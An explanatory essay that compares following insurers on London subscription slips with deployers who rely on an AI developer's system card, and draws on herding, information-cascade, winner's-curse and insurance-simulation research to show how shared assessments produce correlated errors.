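# When many deployers rely on one developer's AI safety evaluation

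## Lead underwriters, AI developers and those who rely on them

Correlated reliance occurs when many parties depend on one assessment, so its errors affect all of them together. The London insurance market has worked with a version of it for centuries. London is a subscription market, where several insurers each take a share of one contract. One insurer, the lead underwriter (or lead), assesses the risk first and sets the price and terms. The others, called followers, take shares on those terms, often after a lighter check of their own.

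Artificial intelligence has a similar arrangement. The developer, the company that trains a model, also runs its safety evaluation, which tests what harm the model can do or help with and whether its safeguards hold. Deployers, such as banks, hospitals, software firms and government offices, then use the model in their own products or work. Much of what they know about the model's dangers comes from the company that sells it to them. A deployer that accepts a bad evaluation has the same kind of problem as an insurer that follows a bad lead, and in both cases many others have made the same mistake. How similar the two cases are depends on how each arrangement works.

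### One risk in the London market

Suppose a shipping company wants £100 million of cover for a vessel, more than any one insurer is willing to provide. (The figures are invented, but the steps are real.) The company hires a broker to approach Lloyd's, the marketplace at the centre of the London insurance market. Underwriters there do not deal directly with policyholders, according to *Introduction to Lloyd's*, a guide from HMRC, the UK tax authority.

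The broker may begin by asking several underwriters for quotes. According to i-law's *Marine Insurance*, a legal textbook, a quote binds nobody. The broker then writes a slip, a short summary of the proposed contract's main terms, and takes it to an underwriter with a reputation for insuring that kind of ship. The two settle the wording and fill in the premium, say £1 million. The underwriter "scratches" the slip by writing on it a name and the share it accepts, called its line. Each line normally creates a separate binding contract, even if the broker never fills the rest of the slip. In that case, though, insurers by custom let the client withdraw.

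Bennett points out in *The Role of the Slip in Marine Insurance Law* that an eminent leader makes a risk easier to sell to other underwriters. Brokers also like to show followers a slip with large lines on it, so they put the small ones at the back or on a separate sheet.

Followers usually learn the lead's price before they commit. The European Commission's *Sector Inquiry under Article 17 of Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2007), a competition review of business insurance, describes a two-step procedure in which premiums and terms almost always end up aligned, whether or not a clause requires it. A follower can still refuse or take a small share of the risk, and it can decide how closely to examine that risk. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Lead and Follow in the Lloyd's and London Market* distinguishes "silent follow", in which an insurer accepts the lead's terms after its own assessment,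 from "blind follow", in which it makes no assessment.

Say the lead writes 30% and five followers write 25%, 20%, 20%, 15% and 15%. The total, 125%, is normal. When the broker closes the slip, every line shrinks in proportion until the total is 100%, so the lead ends up with 24% and the two smallest followers with 12% each. This is called signing down. The broker usually tells the lead beforehand what total to expect, so a lead that wants 24% knows to write 30%. Olmez, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) note in *Exploring the Dynamics of the Specialty Insurance Market* that the lead usually carries the bigger share of the risk and of the premium. In this example, the lead earns £240,000 before costs.

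A fire in the engine room then does £10 million of damage. The lead owes £2.4 million and a 12% follower owes £1.2 million. If another insurer on the slip cannot pay, neither has to cover the shortfall. The model clause in Lloyd's *Binding Authorities US and non-US Combined ("joint") certificates issued by coverholders* (2008) makes an insurer liable "only for the proportion of liability it has underwritten".

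However, the lead handles the claim for the followers. Insurers at Lloyd's trade as syndicates, each run by a company called its managing agent. Under Lloyd's *Receipt and assignment of claims*, the lead's managing agent decides a standard claim for every Lloyd's syndicate on the contract, and it owes them the care of a reasonably competent managing agent. A complex claim also needs the agreement of a second syndicate. A summary of the rules (Lloyd's, 2024) puts the threshold at £2 million for a first-party claim, which is one for the client's own loss, so the fire claim would start out as complex. Followers therefore depend on the lead both to price the risk and to settle the claim.

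### One model on its way to a deployer

In September 2026, Anthropic, an American AI developer, published a system card of more than 200 pages for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A system card is a developer's report on a model's evaluations, published when the model is released.

During training, the developer saves snapshots of the model. There is also a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which shows testers what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports results from the final snapshots unless a section specifies otherwise. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house. It also engaged outside evaluators, who tested versions with and without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, and it considered their input when deciding on the launch. Their work is third-party assessment, which means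 an evaluation, or a check of an evaluation, by someone other than the developer.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. Fable is for general use and blocks certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for vetted customers and also powers a separate product that scans code for security flaws. The deployers of all these products therefore rely on one programme of testing.

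A deployer that wants to start using a model at once gets much of the evidence about its safety only when the model is released. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI promised more details of its safety testing in the system card at launch, and it published its *Safety overview* of the model on the day of release.

Suppose a bank wants a customer-service chatbot. Its staff may read the system card, the summary, or neither, and they may try the model on a few hundred of the bank's own questions. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe such a chatbot as the work of several parties. One supplies the model, another hosts it, the deployer adds guardrails and specific knowledge, and users personalise it. Each party can generally see and control only what it manages.

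The developer has already set some of the terms. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5, the system passed certain requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), some legitimate scientific and security work could also be sent to the weaker model. The bank can accept the service in roughly that form and add to it, or look for another provider.

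### The roles compared

| | London subscription market | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What the first assessor examines | A client's ship, building or liability | The developer's own model |
| First assessor | The lead | The developer, with outside testers it engages |
| What the others receive | The slip, with the lead's price, terms and line | The system card, the terms of use and access to the model |
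| Those who rely on it | Followers | Deployers |
| Their main choice | How large a line to take, if any | Whether to use the model, and for what |
| Who pays whom | The client pays each follower a premium | The deployer pays the developer |
| Who bears the loss | Lead and followers, in proportion | Mostly the deployer and its users, depending on contract and law |

The comparison is weakest on who loses money. A lead that insures 24% of a ship pays 24% of the claim, so followers can see from its share how much it is willing to bet on its own price. A system card has no equivalent figure. A developer earns money when its model is adopted. A serious failure could drive away customers, damage its reputation and perhaps lead to lawsuits, but the developer may bear little of a particular deployer's losses. A lead's stake can also be smaller than it appears. i-law quotes an English judge, Lord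 Justice Scrutton, on well-known underwriters who took more of a risk than they wanted and passed part of it on to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers.

The developer also assesses something it has built and wants to sell, as if the shipyard in the ship example were also the surveyor and the lead. Competition does less to remedy this than in London, where several underwriters can examine the same vessel and offer competing quotes. Insurance Journal (2013) reported that the European risk managers' federation FERMA, in defending the subscription market, said competition takes place when the lead is selected. A bank can compare Anthropic's model with OpenAI's, but it usually won't get competing evaluations of one model from two companies that both had full access to it.

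The two cases also differ in who pays whom. A follower receives a premium for bearing risk, and an error in the lead's assessment can result in a premium that differs from what the expected loss and the cost of bearing the risk would justify. A deployer pays for a useful product, and nobody quotes it a separate price for the danger. If the developer's evaluation is too optimistic, the deployer goes ahead with a use it should have rejected or takes too few precautions.

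A following insurer that doubts the lead underwriter's judgment can cut its share of the risk, say from 15% to 5%. A deployer that doubts a developer's safety evaluation cannot take on a smaller share of the model's flaws in this way, so it mostly has to accept or refuse the model. If it accepts, it can still keep the model away from sensitive tasks or have a person check the answers.

The last difference gives the deployer more reason to check than the follower has. Every insurer on the slip covers the same ship, so a sound assessment by the lead is sound for all of them. But the bank's chatbot differs from the model the developer tested. Neumann and Singh argue that components of an AI system can reinforce or counteract one another in ways that tests of the model alone miss. A deployer can therefore be wrong to infer that its own product is safe, even if the developer is right about the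 model.

### Shared model, shared assessment, shared loss

People who worry about dependence on a few AI developers often have one of three different things in mind, and the remedies differ.

When many decision-makers use one model or closely similar ones, the result is a monoculture. Deployers who share a model also share its flaws, and commissioning separate tests doesn't by itself remove them. Independent testing does raise the chance that somebody finds a flaw. Suppose one competent test has a 20% chance of catching a certain flaw. Ten deployers who all rely on that test have a 20% chance between them. With ten independent tests, each as good, the chance that at least one catches the flaw is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. This gain depends largely on the tests being independent, because ten teams with the same set of test questions are closer to one test than to ten. The other deployers also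 benefit only if the finder tells them or the developer.

Parties who share an assessment all believe the same report, even if they use different models. Ten deployers might use ten different models that one testing firm approved with the same faulty method. Their products would fail in different ways, or not at all, but all ten deployers would be overconfident for the same reason. Switching to another model would not fix this, though a second assessor with a different method might help. Correlated reliance is a problem of shared assessment, and it is worst when the parties also share a model, as when many deployers accept one developer's evaluation of one model.

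A shared loss, which hits all the parties together, is different again and can happen without any error. Six insurers could each survey the ship with great care, agree that the price is fair, and still all pay when it burns, since sharing the loss is the purpose of the contract. A common flaw also need not cause a shared loss. A model that gives dangerous advice about medicines may hurt a pharmacy's customers without affecting a translation agency. But if attackers learn a trick that defeats the model's safeguards, they can try it on every deployer in the same week.

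The insurance comparison can mislead because insurers on a subscription share one loss, while deployers of a shared model can each suffer a separate loss. A £10 million fire costs the insurers £10 million in total, whether there are six of them on the slip or sixty. If the same flaw in a model costs each of six deployers £10 million, the total is £60 million, and a seventh deployer adds to that total without reducing the other six's losses. The nearest London equivalent is an insurer that follows the same lead onto hundreds of slips, so that a repeated pricing error by the lead affects the insurer's whole business.

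### Why deference is often sensible

Followers and deployers should often do only part of the assessment themselves, or none of it.

A lead underwriter that has priced tankers for decades may know far more about them than an insurer that sees a few a year, and have little to learn from it. The gap between an AI developer and its deployers can be wider, because testing whether a model could help someone make a known biological or chemical weapon takes specialists that a bank or a retailer does not employ.

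Deployers also have less access than followers. A follower can ask the broker for information about the ship and set its own price for the risk. A deployer ordinarily has only the released product, with its safeguards on. Without the snapshots or the helpful-only version, it cannot repeat some of the developer's most informative tests, however much it spends. But it can test its own application, which the developer has never seen.

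Repeating the assessment is also expensive. The 12% follower in the example earns £120,000. If a full assessment costs £60,000, the follower spends half its premium on work that the lead has already done, and six insurers doing the same would spend £360,000 of a £1 million premium. Clients would eventually pay for that. A small software firm that adds a chatbot to its website has the same problem, but testing would cost it much more, and its own exposure may justify only a lighter check. But a follower that skips its assessment keeps the whole saving, while everyone on the slip shares the greater risk that the lead's mistake won't be caught in time.

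## Why following can be reasonable and still mislead: the theory

People may follow others to save the cost of an assessment, but also because other people's choices contain information. If a respected insurer has agreed to insure part of the risk on a ship, it probably had good reason to. Two papers from 1992 showed that people who reason this way can all make the same mistake, even when they together know enough to avoid it.

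Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking A has a 51% chance of being the better one, and everyone has also had a private tip. The tips are equally reliable, and 99 of them favour B, but the one person with a tip for A happens to choose first. The second person's tip for B cancels out the first person's tip for A, so she falls back on the initial odds and goes to A too. She would have gone there whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice. He is therefore in the same position she was, as is everyone after him, and all 100 eat at A. If the second person had followed her own tip, the third would have had two tips for B against one for A, and everyone from then on would have gone to B.

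### How often a cascade goes wrong

The restaurant queue is an information cascade, a sequence of decisions in which people copy earlier choices, so their choices no longer reveal their own information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) calculates how often a cascade settles on the wrong choice.

In an insurance version of their model, insurers decide in turn whether to accept the same risk at a fixed price. The risk is equally likely to be good or bad. Each insurer makes a private check that gives the right answer 70% of the time, independently of the others. Each knows what the earlier insurers decided but not why. Suppose the risk is good.

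1. The first insurer follows its own check, so it accepts 70% of the time.
2. If the second insurer's check agrees with the first insurer's decision, it does the same. If not, the two cancel out and it tosses a coin.
3. If both accepted, the third accepts even when its own check comes out badly. It knows that the first insurer's check was favourable and that the second's either was too or lost out to a coin toss. Together these slightly outweigh its own result, leaving a 57% chance that the risk is good. The fourth insurer learns nothing from the third and is in the same position, and so are all the rest.
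4. If the first two disagreed, their decisions cancel out and the third insurer starts afresh.

After two insurers have decided, there is a 59.5% chance that both accepted, a 19.5% chance that both refused, and a 21% chance that they split and the process restarts. So when a pair agrees, it is wrong 19.5 times out of 79, or 24.7% of the time. Restarting doesn't change that ratio. The chance of reaching the eleventh insurer without a cascade is only about 0.04%.

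| How the group decides | How often it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Everyone defers to one assessor who is right 70% of the time | 30% |
| Cascade, with ties broken by a coin | 24.7% |
| Cascade, with ties broken by one's own check | 15.5% |
| Majority vote of 101 independent checks | 0.0013%, or about once in 77,000 |

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later review of the field, gives the formula behind the 15.5%. A hundred insurers in a cascade do far worse than a hundred who vote without consulting one another, and not much better than a single insurer.

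London is closer to the first row of the table than to a queue of equally informed people, because the lead usually knows more than the followers. In the 1992 model, if the best-informed person decides first, everyone else copies immediately. Suppose the lead is right 90% of the time and each follower 70%. Any one follower is right to defer. But if three followers checked independently and all disagreed with the lead, their combined evidence would outweigh the lead's. When all three defer, nobody learns that they would have disagreed. Bikhchandani and colleagues found that everyone from the third person on is better off if the first is slightly less accurate than the others rather than slightly more, because the second person then still uses her own information.

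A system card can reach all deployers before any has decided, so they can all follow it without deciding one after another. The 2021 review covers this case too. If a public signal is slightly more accurate than anyone's private one, even the first person to decide ignores her own information.

### What keeps a cascade going, and what breaks it

The model depends on people seeing decisions without the reasons behind them. If each insurer could read the earlier insurers' checks, the evidence would keep accumulating and later insurers would almost certainly decide correctly. Finely graded decisions can also reveal much of this evidence. For example, a follower that takes a smaller line than usual reveals some doubt, unless the broker hides that line. A deployer's yes-or-no decision to use an AI model reveals much less.

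Refusals are also harder to observe than acceptances. A slip lists the insurers that took a line but not those that declined, and a developer can advertise its customers but has no reason to advertise the companies that turned it down. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a model by other economists in which people see how many others have adopted something, but not how many have rejected it or how late in the queue they are. A cascade of adoption is then almost certain if the population is large enough, whether the thing is good or bad. This result fits deployers better than London insurers, because insurers who follow usually have some idea of their place in the queue.

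Price changes also tend to prevent cascades in a competitive stock market, because a wave of buying raises the price until copying the buyers is no longer attractive. On an insurance slip, however, the following insurers accept the lead insurer's price. Similarly, an AI model's price doesn't necessarily fall because one bank doubted its safety.

Cascades are fragile, though, because they rest on so little evidence. One new piece of public information, even one slightly less reliable than a single private check, can make people consult their own information again. In the 1992 paper's simulation, where private signals were right 75% of the time, the 1,000th person was in a correct cascade 81% of the time. This rose to 86% with an average of one public signal per 1,000 people, and to 98% with an average of ten. A published test by an outsider could have the same effect among deployers.

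That fragility depends on people realising how little they know. Someone who counts 50 adopters as 50 separate endorsements, when 48 of them copied the first two, will be much harder to persuade otherwise. The 2021 review calls this correlation neglect, and in some of the models it covers, people grow increasingly certain of a wrong answer.

### Why nobody pays for a second test

So far the checks have been free. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if each check costs anything, only the first person buys one. The second insurer's own 70% check could at best cancel out the first insurer's decision and leave the second with a toss-up. The check would never improve the decision, so it isn't worth paying for. The third insurer knows that the second bought nothing, and reasons the same way. Everyone then relies on one assessment, and the error rate goes back up to 30%.

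It can go higher still. Suppose followers have a one-in-ten chance of misreading the first insurer's decision. Copying it then makes them right 66% of the time, and their own check would raise that to 70%. If the check costs more than 4% of what is at stake, they won't buy it, though they might well have if they were deciding alone. Their decisions get worse, but they are better off because they save the cost of the check. A deployer that relies on a garbled summary of a system card is in a similar position.

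Free-riding can even prevent the first test. Suppose that ten deployers use the same model, that a test costs £50,000, and that its results would save each deployer £80,000. (These figures are invented.) Each would pay for the test if it knew that nobody else would, but if the results will be shared, each would rather another deployer paid. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If all ten test with the same probability, each does equally well by testing or waiting only when there is a 62.5% chance (50/80) that none of the other nine tests. Each deployer then has about a 5% chance of testing, and there is a 59% chance that nobody tests. With only two deployers, the chance that nobody tests would be 39%.

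The London insurance market largely avoids free-riding by giving one insurer the job of lead and a share large enough to make the work worthwhile. No deployer has that job. The developer tests the model, but it chooses the tests, and a deployer that wants a different one has to pay for it or hope that somebody else will. Deployers have less incentive to free-ride when testing their own products, since nobody else's test covers a bank's particular chatbot. Free-riding should therefore mostly reduce checking of the shared model.

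### Erring in company

Everyone in a cascade wants the right answer, but an underwriter or an official who buys software may care more about looking competent. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argue in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who worry about their reputations can rationally copy other managers and ignore substantial private information, even though this makes society worse off.

In their model, two managers are each either "smart" or "dumb" without knowing which. Smart managers get useful signals about an investment, and these tend to match because smart managers see the same facts, while dumb managers get unrelated noise. Employers in the labour market judge both managers by their choices and the results. If the two make the same wrong choice, both may still be smart and something unforeseeable may have happened, but if they choose differently, it looks more likely that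 one of them is dumb. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, a set of lecture slides, sums this up as "share the blame".

In a simple numerical example, half of all managers are smart, all smart managers get the same signal, which is right 70% of the time, and dumb managers get a coin toss. Employers assume that both managers act on their own signals. They therefore judge the second manager 53% likely to be smart if both managers are wrong, 47% if only the second is right, and 20% if only the second is wrong. Being right alone looks worse than being wrong together because two smart managers never disagree in this extreme case. So if the second manager's signal contradicts the first manager's choice, copying is safer.

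Scharfstein and Stein thought that the result needed this correlation between smart managers' signals. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that the correlation is necessary only in a special case. If people already lean towards one outcome before anyone decides, the second manager may copy the first even when their signals are independent. *Herding* means choosing as others choose, for whatever reason, instead of by one's own assessment. Ottaviani and Sørensen also showed that herding for reputation and herding because of others' information can each occur without the other.

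The difference matters for remedies because someone caught in a cascade wants better evidence and will use it, while someone protecting a reputation may already have that evidence and ignore it. In the model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, experts with a high reputation herd less, partly because a bad outcome harms them less. This suggests that underwriters and officials with secure reputations would be the ones to dissent.

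A following insurer loses money on a bad line no matter how many others took one, so its owners have a reason to punish shared mistakes as well as lone ones. That should weaken the effect in London, though an underwriter can still point to the respected lead insurer on the slip. A company official who chose the most popular AI model has the same excuse, and the company's losses may be harder to trace to that choice. This is all plausible, but the theoretical models don't show how many people think this way.

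### The lowest quote is usually too low

A lead can also mislead its followers without anyone having been careless. Suppose five underwriters quote for the same risk, whose true cost is 100. Their estimates are unbiased, meaning right on average, and their independent errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. The client takes the lowest quote. Although the average of all five is 100, the lowest averages about 88:

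100 − 1.163 × 10 = 88.4

The lowest of five random draws from a normal distribution falls, on average, 1.163 standard deviations below the mean. The winner tends to be whoever underestimated the risk most, which economists call the winner's curse. More competition makes the curse worse, since the lowest of two quotes averages 94.4 and the lowest of ten averages 84.6.

If cover for a ship truly costs £1 million to provide, the lead would charge about £884,000. A follower with a 12% line would receive £106,000 for a risk that costs £120,000. Checking the lead's competence wouldn't help, because all five underwriters are equally competent.

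In principle, the underwriters can correct for this by each adding 11.6 to their estimates, so that the lowest quote averages 100. A follower could make the same allowance if it knew how many underwriters had quoted and how far apart such quotes usually are. Seeing all five quotes would be better still, because their average is unbiased and has a standard deviation of only 4.5. But a follower that learns only the winning price can't calculate that average.

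The real bias is probably smaller than in this example. Clients and brokers choose leads for their reputation as well as their price, and underwriters who use similar data will make similar errors. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the lowest quote averages about 92. But all five quotes would share part of the same error, and comparing them will not reveal it.

Deployers who choose the model with the best reported safety score face the same problem. Suppose five models take the same test, and half the variance in their scores comes from real differences in safety and half from chance. Then about half of the best model's lead over the average is luck. It is still the best choice on the evidence, but it is probably less safe than its score suggests, so a deployer that bases its precautions on the score will take too few. A developer that tested several versions and released the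 one with the best score would add a similar bias before any deployer saw the result.

### When leads allow for it

Experienced leads presumably know about the winner's curse. *To Follow the Lead or Retrocede to Followers?* (Liu, 2024) models a reinsurance market in which leads allow for it perfectly. Several leads compete for one client's risk. The risk would cost each of them the same amount, and each has its own private estimate of that amount. No lead has enough capital to take the whole risk. If the risk requires £100 million of capital and a lead has £24 million, the lead keeps 24%. Its followers, who know nothing about the risk, take the other 76% at the lead's price.

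A lead in this model realises that if it wins, its rivals must all have thought worse of the risk than it did. It therefore makes a less generous offer than its own estimate would suggest, which Liu calls shading. And because each lead knows something that the others don't, competition doesn't remove all the profit. If the premium is P, the expected cost is C and the lead's share is α, then:

- the lead's expected profit is α(P − C);
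- the followers' expected profit is (1 − α)(P − C).

The client pays a premium of £1.05 million against an expected cost of £1 million, which leaves an expected profit of £50,000. The lead makes £12,000 of this, and the followers share the other £38,000 without having assessed anything.

Knowing that followers rely on the lead therefore isn't enough to tell whether the price is too low or too high. If leads ignore selection, the price is too low and followers lose money. If leads correct for it, as Liu's leads do, the price is somewhat high and followers gain at the client's expense.

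Liu proposes an alternative based on retrocession, in which a reinsurer passes on part of a risk it has already taken. The leads bid for the whole risk, the client publishes all the bids, and the winner then auctions the part it can't keep to followers. The followers can work out each lead's estimate from its bid, so nobody has a private advantage over them, and competition between them drives their profit to zero. The leads also bid lower than before, because a low bid now signals to followers that the risk looks good, so they will accept the resold share for a smaller premium. The client pays less and the lead earns more, because the two divide what the followers used to make. Liu acknowledges that the design is not widely used, perhaps because of its complexity, and that the larger profits could tempt leads to collude.

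The assumption that followers know nothing is the weakest one for London. Liu also considers followers with some information, but only information that the leads' own estimates already cover. The model therefore assumes that a follower's independent check is worthless, so it can't show that real followers should stop checking. It also doesn't let followers refuse the lead's price, which real followers can do.

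Disclosure may also weaken the incentive to pay for information, an effect Liu's model leaves out. *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009) describes conditions under which fund managers with good reputations pay for information and those with poor reputations copy them. Requiring managers to disclose their portfolios more often could protect investors, but it would also make copying easier. Liu takes the leads' information as given, so the model can't show whether leads would still pay for good estimates once followers could infer them from the bids.

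Most of the gains and losses Liu describes don't apply to AI, because deployers receive no premium and no one resells them a share of the risk. But if several assessments of the same model existed, publishing all of them instead of only the winning one would help deployers too.

Liu also finds that a client with private information about its risk does best to reveal it, because insurers will assume the worst if it keeps quiet. Developers might feel the same pressure to publish bad test results. But Liu notes that this argument can fail when disclosure is costly or when outsiders don't know whether the information exists. If a system card has no result for some danger, a deployer may not be able to tell whether the developer got a bad result or never ran the test.

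## Simulations of insurers that share risks and models

When 100 assessors agree, the value of their agreement depends on how far they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose they all estimate the same thing, such as the expected loss on a ship. Their estimates are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of n such estimates is then only as accurate as the average of a smaller number of independent ones:

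effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Why are experts correlated?* credits this approach to Clemen and Winkler, who in 1985 asked how many independent experts would leave a decision-maker with the same uncertainty as a given number of correlated ones. If each estimate has an error variance of σ², the average of n independent estimates has an error variance of σ²/n. If the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of r, that variance is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)r, because errors in the same direction don't cancel.

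| Correlation between errors | 10 judgements are worth | 100 judgements are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.3, 100 judgements are worth about 3.3 independent ones, and the last 90 of them add only about half a judgement. Even a million assessors could not get past 1/r, which is also about 3.3. (The 0.3 is only an illustration, though researchers have measured how far AI models' errors coincide.)

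### The same average with a worse extreme

Suppose 100 deployers use the same AI model, and each has a 5% chance of missing a dangerous flaw in it. If they check independently, on average five of them miss it. More than ten miss it about 1% of the time, and the chance that all 100 do is effectively zero.

Now suppose they all rely on one test that has a 5% chance of missing the flaw. The average number of misses is still five, but either all 100 miss the flaw or none do. The standard deviation of the number of misses rises from 2.2 to 21.8. If they ran separate checks whose results had a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation would be 12.1, so a moderate correlation produces more than half the spread of complete dependence.

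An advantage of the shared test is that usually no deployer misses the flaw, whereas with independent checks at least one does 99.4% of the time. If each miss does the same harm regardless of the others, the expected harm is equal. The shared test is worse if simultaneous failures do extra damage, as when every hospital in a city loses the same system and none can take another's patients. Insurers have this problem too, because if many fail together, the remaining insurers may be unable to replace the lost cover.

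### Sharing losses in a simulated Lloyd's

Researchers have written simulations to see what difference followers make to the London market, because nobody can rerun the real market without them. In these simulations, each insurer and broker acts on fixed rules, and the results for the whole market emerge from their dealings.

Olmez and colleagues simulated five insurers and 25 brokers over 50 years. Each risk has on average 0.1 claims a year, and the average claim is $3 million, so the fair price is $300,000. The insurers don't know the fair price, so they estimate it from past claims, weighting their own experience and the industry's equally. A broker asks two insurers for a lead quote and takes the cheaper one. By default, the lead offers to take 50% of the risk, and each follower offers to take 10%.

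Without leads and followers, prices stayed around $300,000 but varied a good deal, and some insurers went bankrupt. With them, prices settled closer to $300,000, no insurer failed, and the insurers' loss ratios (claims divided by premiums) moved together.

The amounts of capital help explain why no insurer failed. Each insurer starts with $10 million, so an average claim would cost it 30% of its initial capital if it bore the whole risk, 15% if it had a lead's usual line and 3% if it had a follower's. Sharing also gives each insurer a small part of many claims instead of all of a few, which is a better sample for estimating the price. These samples overlap, so the insurers' prices become more alike as well as more accurate. The similarity does no harm here because the data they share are good.

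Olmez and colleagues said in the abstract of the paper's 2023 version that syndication makes price estimates more accurate. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they instead emphasised "less volatile and more coupled loss experiences".

In the simulation, each follower prices the risk itself, compares its price with the lead's and uses the comparison to decide how much of the risk to take. A lead that charges too little should therefore attract less support. The simulation doesn't test blind following, so these results don't show that it is safe.

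Olmez and colleagues divide the follower's price by the lead's and treat a ratio above one as a reason to take a larger line. This seems backwards, because a follower that would charge $330,000 should be less willing to take a share at the lead's price of $300,000. The ratio is probably inverted only in the written description. If it is also inverted in the program, followers take their largest lines at prices they think are too low.

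The scenario with leads and followers also contains no catastrophes. Claims arrive separately, and insurers soon have enough of them to correct a bad price. Olmez and colleagues simulated catastrophes that hit many policies in one region at once, but only in scenarios without followers. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how followers fare when a lead misjudges the risk of a rare disaster.

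The researchers ran the simulation only a limited number of times because it needed a lot of computing, and they didn't calibrate it to market data. They call the results "strong quantitative justification" for the structure of Lloyd's, but that claim is too strong for a proof of concept. The corresponding author also works at Ki, an insurer at Lloyd's, and Ki's *Building an agent-based model of the Lloyd's of London market* presents the simulation as the company's own.

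### Followers who take the lead's price

Bi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-based Modeling and Simulation of Ambiguity in Catastrophe Insurance Markets*, model a market that is closer to blind following and includes catastrophes. They simulated six insurers and 30 brokers for 600 months, and repeated this 100 times. The insurer with the lowest quote leads and takes half the risk. Randomly chosen followers then take 10% each at the lead's price. A follower must be willing to insure the risk, but its own price doesn't affect its share. Covering the other half takes five followers and there are only five other insurers, so every willing insurer joins. The lead takes whatever is left.

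Bi and colleagues compared this lead-follow market with an ordinary market, in which the cheapest insurer takes the whole risk. The lead-follow market had fewer bankruptcies and lower premiums. It also insured at least 1,250 contracts on average, while the ordinary market insured fewer than that. In another experiment, three of the six insurers started with half as much capital as the others. The ordinary market then built up about 1.5 times as much capital as the lead-follow market but still had more bankruptcies.

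All six insurers use the same range of catastrophe models, from one that gives the true probability of a ruinous loss to one that gives a tenth of it. The insurers differ only in their capital and in how much weight they give to the more pessimistic models. The most cautious insurer holds enough capital to keep its chance of ruin to 0.5%. The least cautious also aims for 0.5%, but it relies on the most optimistic model, so its true chance of ruin can be as high as 5%.

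In some runs, Bi and colleagues fixed all six insurers at the least cautious setting, so they all made the same tenfold mistake. Even then, fewer failed in the lead-follow market than in the ordinary one. This is some evidence that sharing losses helps even when every insurer is wrong in the same way. But the simulation doesn't include insurers that use different catastrophe models and are wrong in different ways, so it can't show how much sharing the same error harms them.

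These results also don't independently confirm those from Olmez and colleagues. Zhe Feng of Ki is an author of both papers, the consultancy Accenture and the Alan Turing Institute supported both projects, and Bi and colleagues took many of their settings from the earlier work.

### Sharing a model's errors

In 1693, French ships attacked an Anglo-Dutch convoy of about 400 merchant ships, and 33 underwriters went bankrupt. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2021) uses the disaster as an early example of much of the industry underestimating the same danger.

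Insurers usually buy their catastrophe models from specialist companies, three of which dominate the business. Heinrich and colleagues cite surveys by Bermuda's financial regulator in which the share of insurers and reinsurers using only one company's model rose from 39% in 2011 to 59% in 2017, while the share using all three fell from 21% to zero. Heinrich and colleagues think European rules requiring certified risk models have contributed to this concentration.

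The simulation by Heinrich and colleagues has no lead insurers or followers. Each customer approaches one insurer at a time, so insurers don't share contracts, but those using the same risk model can make the same error. There are 20,000 properties in four regions, and a catastrophe affects every property in one region. Each insurer uses one of up to four risk models. All four are equally accurate overall, but each underestimates the danger in a different region and overestimates it in the other three. They ran the simulation 400 times each with one, two, three and four models in use. Each run covered 4,000 months, or 333 years, and the same catastrophes struck at the same times whatever the number of models.

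| Models in use | Events in which over 10% of firms failed | The same, without reinsurance | Uninsured properties, compared with one model | Number of insurers, compared with one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4,212 | 4,385 | – | – |
| Two | 3,013 | 2,453 | −25% | +18% |
| Three | 1,981 | 1,686 | −40% | +22% |
| Four | 1,561 | 1,229 | −50% | +21% |

A typical run with one model had about ten events in which more than a tenth of firms failed, compared with about four in a run with four models. The worst events were also smaller with four models. Events in which more than 27% of firms failed were rare outliers, whereas with one model the worst events could cause more than a third of all firms to fail. But the total number of events in which any firm failed hardly changed, so diversity mainly affected how many firms failed at once, as it did with the 100 deployers.

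Model diversity also increased coverage. Insurers in the simulation try to carry a similar amount of risk in each region. When they all use the same model, they all think the same region is the safest and want extra business there, but it contains only a quarter of the properties. They then struggle to balance their risk across regions and turn customers away elsewhere. With four models, each region looks safe to some insurers.

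Some of that extra cover may come from insurers that underestimate the danger, so it isn't entirely a good sign. But the industry as a whole was sturdier with four models than with one. Insurers had 55% more spare capital, and premiums were less than 1% higher.

Reinsurance slightly reduced the number of large failures when all firms used the same model, but increased it by 17% to 27% when two or more models were in use. Reinsurance connects firms that would otherwise fail separately, as it did in the London reinsurance spiral of the 1980s.

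Extra capital reduced large failures more than extra models did. The figures in the table are for firms that held twice the capital their risk model required. When firms held only the required capital, there were 22,486 large failures with one model and 10,323 with four. Firms that all used one flawed model but held double the capital therefore had fewer than half as many large failures as firms with four models and only the required capital. A deployer's nearest equivalent to extra capital is a precaution that still works if the developer's evaluation is wrong, such as having a person check important answers.

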